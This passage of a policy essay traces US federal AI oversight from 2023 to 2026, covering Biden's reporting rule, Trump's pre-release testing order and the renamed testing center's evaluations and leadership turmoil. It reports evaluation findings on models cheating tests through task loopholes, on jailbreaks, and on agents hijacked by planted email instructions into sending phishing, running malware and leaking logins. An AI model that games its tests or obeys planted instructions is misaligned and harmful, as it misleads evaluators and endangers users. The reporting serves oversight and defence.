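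Trump therefore cancelled a duty just as it was about to matter, and spared companies very little paperwork. The bureau expected the new survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, at businesses that spend billions on computing. If the burden on industry explains the revocation, it must have been mainly what companies feared would follow from reporting, such as licensing or delays to a release.

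### Pre-release access returns in June 2026

Trump came close to abandoning the replacement as well. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else (quoted in the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The draft reportedly asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. White House officials and people in the industry had worried about the draft's effect on innovation, according to the consulting firm EY.

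Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, with a 30-day limit. The law firm Arnold & Porter titled its analysis of the order *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The scheme has two parts, both due by 1 August 2026. In the first, set out in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". In the second, officials work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to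 strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public, so the government may see a model considerably earlier than ordinary customers do. Trump also stated that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks he probably included this to answer concerns raised during drafting.

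The order left much unsettled. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that Trump had not defined a covered frontier model, had provided no new money, and had not made clear which organizations should do some of the technical work. It also warned that 30 days might be too short to identify a model's risks, and that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

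Officials also learn about frontier models through other channels. EY also reports that on 5 May, four weeks before Trump signed the order, the testing center at NIST announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had promised NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. In a separate memorandum three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff. Officials who use a model every day will learn something about its abilities, but daily use doesn't replace a systematic search for dangerous abilities.

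Observers disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute that often criticizes the administration, argues that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval. It cites the administration's sudden decision to restrict access to Anthropic's models on vaguely described national security grounds. It also cites the Department of Defense's decision in February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

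The February dispute was about how the military could use a product, not whether the government could test it, so it shows that the administration is willing to punish a company, but not that companies are penalized for refusing tests. The restriction on access is more relevant. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, which is more than Biden's officials could have done under section 4.2.

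### The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the states

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. It also changes how information reaches the government, because an auditor hired by a company reports first to that company, and the government learns only what the company or the auditor passes on.

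Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether companies should have to notify the government of AI incidents. Such a rule would make reporting mandatory again, but companies would report after something had gone wrong, whereas Biden's requirement applied from the time a company planned to train a model.

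California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's federal reporting requirement, which has ended. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

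Trump has tried to replace such state laws with a national approach. The "Federal Reporting and Disclosure Standard" section of a December 2025 order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directs the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding. That proceeding could lead to new federal policies on AI disclosure and reporting, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. In Congress, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would go further and require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

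### Old and new compared

| | Biden's duty, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with no authority for licensing | Voluntary and unenforceable | Mandatory for large developers |
| Scope | Training plans, security of weights and red-team results above a computing threshold; large clusters | Access to models that the NSA designates for their hacking ability | Companies' internal controls | Safety frameworks and serious incidents |
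| Recipient | Department of Commerce | Treasury, NSA, cybersecurity agency and others | External auditors and company boards | State agencies and the public |
| Publicity | Confidential | Classified benchmarks, with results shared with developers where appropriate | No general duty to publish | Companies publish their frameworks |

The federal government clearly gave something up when it replaced mandatory reporting with voluntary testing. A developer with an alarming model has the most reason to decline a voluntary test, and Biden's reporting requirement would have covered that developer as well as the cooperative ones.

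Scope is harder to judge. Biden's officials would have received documents about a model, while Trump's may receive the model itself, which would let testers look for abilities that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A threshold based on measured hacking ability can also catch a small, efficient model that stays below 10^26 operations. But testers can measure a model's abilities only once it is built, near the end of development. A company can calculate its planned computing power in advance, so Biden's approach could have given officials months of warning.

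The June scheme also drops some subjects that the reporting requirement covered. It measures only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but could evade human control by other means or help someone make a biological weapon. The voluntary agreements with the testing center may fill part of this gap.

The change in who receives the information affects who can use it. In 2023 Biden assigned NIST, a civilian agency, to write the testing guidance on which companies' reports would be based. In 2026 Trump told the agencies in charge merely to consult NIST, through the Secretary of Commerce, and let the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models count. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark.

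Ending Biden's reporting requirement affected the public's access to information less than one might expect. The requirement would not have informed the public directly, because federal law protected companies' answers as business secrets. The main public source of federal test results was the center at NIST, which had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

### Wording and the revocation

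If neutral presentation protects a measure, the reporting duty should have had some protection, because by 2024 officials had presented it as a matter of defense industry as well as safety. Biden's order openly called it a safety measure. In the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put it in a chapter of the code on industrial surveys and justified it by the needs of arms manufacturers. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) makes a similar defense argument. In it, Raimondo said the rule would help "bolster our national defense", and a colleague compared it with the bureau's long history of surveying defense suppliers. A Republican administration could have adopted most of this language, but it did not save the rule.

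Supporters of neutral wording can reply that the rewording was late and incomplete. The bureau named Biden's order in its opening summary and its list of legal authorities, and repeatedly referred to "safety" and "dangerous capabilities". National defense is not a neutral purpose either, since it replaces the fear of AI with the fear of America's enemies. The case is evidence against the idea that more congenial wording can rescue a measure already tied to the other party, but it is weaker evidence about a measure that its makers presented as plain statistics from the start.

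Trump's order is the stronger evidence that wording was not decisive. He writes in it that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", and he builds the scheme around hacking, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. His government did not object to examining frontier models for dangerous abilities, or to saying so, but developers could now decline.

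That points to the burden on industry. Trump complained of "barriers" in January 2025. In May 2026 he cancelled even a voluntary scheme because he thought it might slow companies down, and he signed it only after officials had shortened the access period, with an explicit assurance that nobody was creating a license. But the administration also forced one company to suspend access to a model, so it does not oppose all burdens. It seems to prefer pressure it can apply case by case, at its own discretion, to standing duties on every large developer.

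The first measure's tie to Biden explains the sequence about as well as its wording does. Trump opens the June order by boasting of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration, then assigns tasks that resemble some of Biden's. He may have wanted the function but not his predecessor's version of it. Or he may have changed his mind because models had become much better at hacking in the seventeen months between the two decisions, in which case neither the wording nor the author of the first measure mattered much.

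The replacement was both lighter and Trump's own, so we can't tell whether burden or authorship explains the change. A compulsory duty in Trump's name would separate the two explanations. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends mandatory notice of incidents and Trump adopts it, the burden explanation will look weaker and the authorship explanation stronger. If he refuses but keeps the voluntary tests, burden will look stronger and authorship weaker.

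## The AI Safety Institute's new name and mission in 2025

The AI Safety Institute dates from the same week as Biden's reporting requirement, but it imposed no duties on anyone, and developers could decline to deal with it. It should have been fairly safe if Trump cancelled measures because they were burdensome, but in trouble if he cancelled them because they were Biden's. It kept its name for more than four months after the revocation, and then Lutnick gave it a new name and a new list of tasks.

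### Who created the institute

Revoking an executive order closes an office only if the office depends on that order. In section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, and procedures for red-team tests. He did not mention an institute in that section, although in section 4.3 he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish a new body called the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

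On the day Biden signed his AI executive order, Commerce officials divided up the work. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, they put NIST's experts in charge of the technical side but did not mention an institute either. The department announced the institute later that week, while Raimondo was attending an AI safety summit in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the department would establish it through NIST to "support" the responsibilities Biden had assigned.

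The department created the institute, and the order supplied much of its workload. Revoking the order therefore ended those assignments but did not abolish the institute. The trade publication MeriTalk incorrectly reported in 2025 that the order had created the institute. If it had, the revocation would have removed the institute's legal basis.

NIST also had an older law to work under. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to NIST's part of the federal code, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. NIST can therefore work on AI standards and measurement under any president. But the act did not create a safety institute, so Lutnick could have closed the office without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. The review that Trump ordered in January 2025 gave him an occasion to do so. The institute's survival therefore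 shows that somebody in the new administration wanted it, or at least did not mind it.

Politically, the institute was plainly Biden's. The Department of Commerce put his name in the headline of the founding announcement, and NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* repeated that the agency had acted at his direction. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. When Commerce announced her appointment, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard praised her part in designing the executive order.

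### Agreements with developers, and a bad winter

In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Neither memorandum was legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute therefore depended on the companies' goodwill, but the memoranda also created no legal obligations that Trump could cancel when he revoked the order.

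By the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce had staffed the institute and formed a consortium of about 280 members around it. After the change of administration, Kelly left in February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weak job protection. Cuts on that scale especially threatened the institute because it had hired nearly all its staff in the previous year.

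Leadership was also unsettled at NIST, the institute's parent agency. In June 2025, NIST showed its advisory committee a slide of leadership changes (NIST, 2025). Six of the seven people on it were serving in an acting capacity, as was NIST's director.

The institute kept "safety" in its name for the first 134 days of Trump's second term. This is evidence against the crudest version of the argument about wording, that an alarming title is enough to get an office closed. The evidence is weak, though, because a new government takes months to get to its smaller offices, and the institute had lost its director in that time.

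### The June statement, task by task

In a statement the U.S. Department of Commerce published on 3 June 2025, Lutnick introduced the change by complaining that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The institute had issued no regulations, and companies were free to ignore its guidelines, so he seems to have been talking about Biden's AI policy in general. He also promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", which is a reason to keep the institute's testers.

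The six tasks that he then set out can be compared with what Commerce had announced in November 2023.

| Subject | Founding mission, November 2023 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Dangers to test for | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
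| Partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Developers, private evaluators and other federal agencies, including the intelligence agencies |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention |
| Outside researchers | Testing environments for their use | No mention |
| Foreign models | No mention | Their capabilities and adoption, possible backdoors, "malign foreign influence" |
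| Other governments | Joint work with institutes in allied countries | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; US dominance of international standards |

Lutnick kept the work that people worried about catastrophe would most have wanted to save. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead the government's unclassified tests of whether models can help with hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. His word "demonstrable" narrows the scope somewhat. Testers can already show that a model finds software flaws, but a tendency to escape human control is harder to show in a test. Lutnick did not mention that risk, though his phrase "such as" leaves the list open.

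The cuts mostly affect the public side of the institute's work. The list of partners no longer includes civil society or academia. The phrase "known impacts", which covered harms AI systems were already causing, is also gone. The U.S. Department of Commerce's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The additions made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and required it to monitor the products of "adversaries". It also had to represent American interests against foreign regulators. This lobbying fits poorly with measurement in one small office. A foreign government that receives a test result from the center has some reason to ask whether the result is measurement or lobbying.

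Some work continued despite being left off the list. NIST later reported a joint exercise with the British institute (which had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name) and publications by an international network "for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science". The network had first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the collaboration continued after it dropped "safety" from its name.

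### Trump makes the center his own

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center had to support the science of measuring AI models and publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems themselves, as quoted in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The plan also called for a research program on interpreting and controlling AI systems, led by the Defense Department's research agency with the center as a partner. Lutnick had left control off his list seven weeks earlier, in June.

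The plan matters for the argument about authorship because, after July 2025, a center that Biden's government had founded was also carrying out a Trump policy. Lutnick began his comment on the center's first big publication with the words "Thanks to President Trump's AI Action Plan". A president can adopt an office fairly easily by giving it new assignments, and its staff can then point to those assignments when anyone asks whose project the office is.

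In the summer of 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that NIST should concentrate on first-rate standards and a common framework for evaluating AI, and should leave measures for particular sectors to industry, as Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, recalled in March 2026. This role closely fits the idea of neutral capacity, and Kratsios's remarks support the view that such work appealed to the new government. But he spoke after the decision to keep the center, so his remarks cannot show that this appeal saved it.

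### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the center published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. Its staff used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and they had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST reported these main results:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
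- One American model, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), did about as well as the best DeepSeek model at 35 percent lower cost.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
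- Agents running on that same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to obey instructions that an attacker had planted.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The fourth result concerns agent hijacking. An AI agent that handles someone's email has to read messages from strangers, who can hide commands in them. In the center's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. NIST calls this a key area of focus and refers to the testers' own work on it a year earlier. Both this test and the jailbreaking test are the sort of work the AI Safety Institute existed to do.

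The founding mission included nothing like the test of political narratives. Two testers with different politics can agree on whether a piece of malware ran, but deciding which answers about China are misleading takes more judgement. In this case, the people deciding worked for a government in competition with China.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", but the center's own scores are more mixed. They appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a shorter study from December 2025 of a model by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. On a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, the best American model scored 66.7 percent and DeepSeek's best scored 36.7. On a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 90.2 and 89.0. Among models that are free to download, DeepSeek's best beat the American model gpt-oss in software engineering, by 54.8 to 42.6, and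 in both mathematics tests.

The December study is also more measured in tone. The center found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models, and saw it as a sign that China's AI industry was gaining depth. It reported that Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 in mathematics. This suggests that the testers could still publish results that did not fit the Secretary's account, at least when the model was foreign.

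### Agents, agencies and a taskforce that kept its name

Other work was less tied to China. NIST published the center's advice on models that cheat in tests, for instance by exploiting a loophole in a task's setup. It recommends that evaluators read the transcripts, close the loopholes and write clearer rules. This is about as pure a bridging measure as the center produced, because people with different concerns can support it. Someone who fears that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend will see such cheating as an early example, while a procurement officer will see that it inflates scores.

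The center's requests for comment followed a similar principle. In January 2026 it asked for information on making AI agents secure because, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), insecure agents may affect public safety, undermine consumer confidence and slow adoption. On 17 February the center launched a wider effort, which NIST described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with one another, and research into agents' security and identity. The research includes ways to authenticate an agent, so that a bank, for example, could check whose instructions the agent is following. By the end of March 2026 the initiative consisted mostly of questions and invitations, with comment deadlines from 9 March to 2 April listed in NIST's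 *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

In March 2026 the center also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. Under the agreement, as Hansen describes it, the center's staff choose and interpret benchmarks, test tools on real federal work, and write checklists for other agencies. Little of this work concerns catastrophic risk, but it gives the center users inside the government who need its help whatever they think of AI risk. The argument for neutral measures depends on such users. The work also takes up staff time that could otherwise go to testing for dangerous capabilities.

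The interagency taskforce fits the argument less well. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The founding members listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* include the Department of Defense and its National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They pool experts and equipment to test models for dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

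The TRAINS taskforce carried out a national security memorandum from Biden. According to the opening of the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he issued the memorandum to fulfil section 4.8 of the order Trump later revoked. The taskforce's name and purpose are openly about risk, yet it kept the name and went on growing under the renamed center. NIST counted more than ten participating agencies by May 2026, though the growth is hard to measure because the founding list mixes whole departments with their parts. Officials removed "safety" from the institute's name but left "risks" in the taskforce's. One possible reason is that "safety" had become partisan, linked with bias and misinformation, while "national security" had not. Another is that the taskforce included the Defense and Energy departments, which would have noticed its closure.

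### Continuity or a change of priorities

Two early verdicts on the renaming disagreed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The group added that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun under the first Trump administration. This was useful to point out to a president who disliked his predecessor's projects, and it shows advocates emphasizing who started the work as well as how it was described.

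Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard a month later, thought the name change marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He wrote that the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and for public accountability, while the new one puts innovation, speed and global competition first.

Both were judging the center by a press release, because it had published little under its new name. Carson's group also wanted the center to survive, so it had good reason to welcome whatever Lutnick had kept. The later record supports Carson's view of the center's methods, as it kept testing for hacking and weak safeguards with many of the same techniques. The record also supports Carvao's view of the center's purpose, because its choices of what to test and publish shifted toward Chinese competitors and federal buyers. This is conversion in Hacker, Pierson and Thelen's sense, but only partial, since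 the center kept its skills. By March 2026, though, it had lost much of its value as a public check on American developers.

### The four tests in March 2026

In March 2026 the center was still part of NIST, and other agencies were signing agreements with it. Its resources are harder to assess. MacKenzie noted that the administration had proposed maintaining funding for AI research, but that broad category doesn't show how much the center would receive. Carson was already asking Congress to ensure the center had enough money and authority. Two model evaluations, a standards initiative and a procurement agreement in under a year imply a working staff, though not necessarily one that could keep up with every major release.

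The promise of access to unreleased models set the original institute apart, but the center's published tests do not show that this access continued. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, and the American models in the comparison were already on the market, so the center could have run all those tests without privileged access. The access probably did continue in some form, since Lutnick had kept voluntary agreements among the center's tasks and NIST referred in March 2026 to its "ongoing work with leading AI companies", but it still depended on companies that could withdraw.

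The center had slipped furthest in making its findings public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had published results from their tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. In 2025, under its new name, the center published two evaluations, both of Chinese models compared with American ones. They showed how easily DeepSeek's safeguards failed, but not whether the next American model would help an amateur make a weapon. The center also hadn't faced the harder test of its independence, a damaging result about an American company. Its staff would have had to bring that result to a Secretary who had made them the industry's point of contact and could still close their office on his own authority.

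## How the White House took closer control of the testing center in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the testing center had most of the features that, according to the argument for neutral wording, should help a measure last. Its name no longer included the word "safety", Trump had given it tasks of his own, and other federal agencies were using its advice. Over the next eight months it lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its test results, under the same administration that had renamed it. These events show that a neutral description gave the center little protection once its work began to matter to powerful people in its own government. Because the presidency did not change hands, they don't show whether neutral measures outlast risk-framed ones when it does.

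Several key facts come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously and may have taken sides in the disputes they described.

### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had lost the job by Thursday. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to the extract in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, when the Department of Defense designated it a supply chain risk.

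The Department of Commerce gave a milder account, in which it made the decision itself. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Burns and then, while he was still completing the formalities of joining, picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. If the White House made the decision, the center was already answering to the White House more than six months before anyone reported a change in its chain of command.

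The White House cannot have been purely hostile to Anthropic that month. On 17 April, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would meet the company's head, Dario Amodei, about Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Within a week, the White House was talking to Anthropic about a dangerous model and, if the Post's sources are right, removing a former Anthropic researcher who would have tested such models.

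Fall, who had spent most of his career managing government research, was a safer choice politically. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, after more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Nimitz Tech, linked Burns's removal to the government's wider difficulty recruiting technical talent. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at one of a few companies, so barring former employees of a company in disfavor would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

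### Five agreements and a missing web page

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and now had agreements with five leading developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government testers could examine models before public release, test them again afterwards, and work in classified settings with evaluators from the TRAINS taskforce.

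The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. This makes the tests more informative, because testers learn little about whether a model can write malicious code if it refuses to, and users may later find a way around the refusal. As of March, the center's published work had not shown whether it still had access to unreleased models. It now said that it did, but the count of evaluations is its own, and it had published only a few of the results.

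According to NIST, the center had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. It had also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

The Department of Commerce removed the details of the three new agreements from its website within a week of announcing them. On the afternoon of 11 May the page showed an error message, and the link later led to the center's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' questions (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

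A month later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials had given instructions to remove the page. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration was still drafting the June order on pre-release testing when the page disappeared, and it may not have wanted the center to look like the chosen tester before the president had decided. Nobody has reported that the agreements ended.

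### The instruction to stop publishing

Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later, the same article reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The sources for this were also unnamed, and they said the center was still testing models internally. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing" and praised Cairncross. In her quoted statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

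Officials could have had good security reasons for a halt. Criminals can use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to use and which of its safeguards to attack. Developers who can read the test questions can train on them, which makes the scores less meaningful. The NSA, which now had to decide which models the June order covered, probably knows more than NIST does about how foreign hackers work.

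Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the center, but he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings helped American researchers and companies build better tests, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He based his case on competition and security and did not mention AI escaping human control. Budd, a member of the president's party, is the kind of defender that a bridging measure should attract. In November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped.

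The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers found it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other downloadable Chinese models, but warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. They also rated American and Chinese models on a common scale, on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

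Later in July, the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quoted their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations. The center also kept issuing guidance, publishing advice under its newest name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

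Both July assessments concerned Chinese models that anyone can download. Since the Kimi report dealt with hacking, the most sensitive subject, the halt seems to have depended on whose model the center had tested as well as on what it had found. One innocent explanation is that attackers can already examine a downloadable model for as long as they like, so a government report on it gives them little new information. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal more, though officials could still publish a short summary without the details.

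### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the government faced an emergency for which it might want testers on hand. The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators later described the sequence of events in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out to be a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for all users worldwide.

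On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

The center had only a small part in these decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. Neither the test nor the briefing appears to have had much effect. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar.

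An unnamed White House official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the administration "never wanted this to happen" and had no choice. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. If the official was right, the administration acted on a real technical danger, and the government's own testers would presumably have played a central role in assessing it, but the public record does not show that they did.

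Fall was more active after the models were shut down. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and Financial Express, citing Politico, links him to the talks on restoring access. But according to Transformer, it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to reopen the models.

The case for keeping skilled staff in place until a crisis depends on the president turning to them when it comes. In June 2026 the testers were in place, had examined the model and could discuss a repair with the company's engineers. But no law requires the government or the companies to follow the testers' findings, and Trump's advisers decided the matter largely without them.

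Britain's AI Security Institute had more visible results. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the American center found. The center may have found some and kept them private, so this is weak evidence about its skill and better evidence of how little of its work the public could see.

### Fall's resignation and questions from Congress

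The Department of Commerce confirmed to Axios on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months (*Scoop*, 2026). A department spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the center's acting director (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Fall was the third testing chief to leave under Trump in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That month the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Department of Commerce as a participant but left out the center.

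Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in his letter of 13 August that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. That is a fair reading of the reporting on Burns. But the department confirmed only that Fall had resigned, and being sidelined would have given him a reason to leave voluntarily.

Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the departures, the missing web page and the halt to publication. He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report fits that complaint, since CAISI said it covered the model's capabilities, security and safeguards.

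Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to publish such findings "as appropriate", but his officials let the propaganda test lapse while a Democrat defended it. A presidential assignment did not guarantee that the work would continue, even under the president who had given it.

The five senators had written ten days earlier to ask which agencies and officials judge the risk of a model, and they named the center among seven bodies whose roles they wanted explained. They also asked whether independent experts could help design the tests. Their main worry was that customers who cannot predict when the government will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They thought clear public standards would prevent that. The next day, one of the signatories issued a press release with the complaint in its headline, Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration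 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

### A third name and an informal line to the White House

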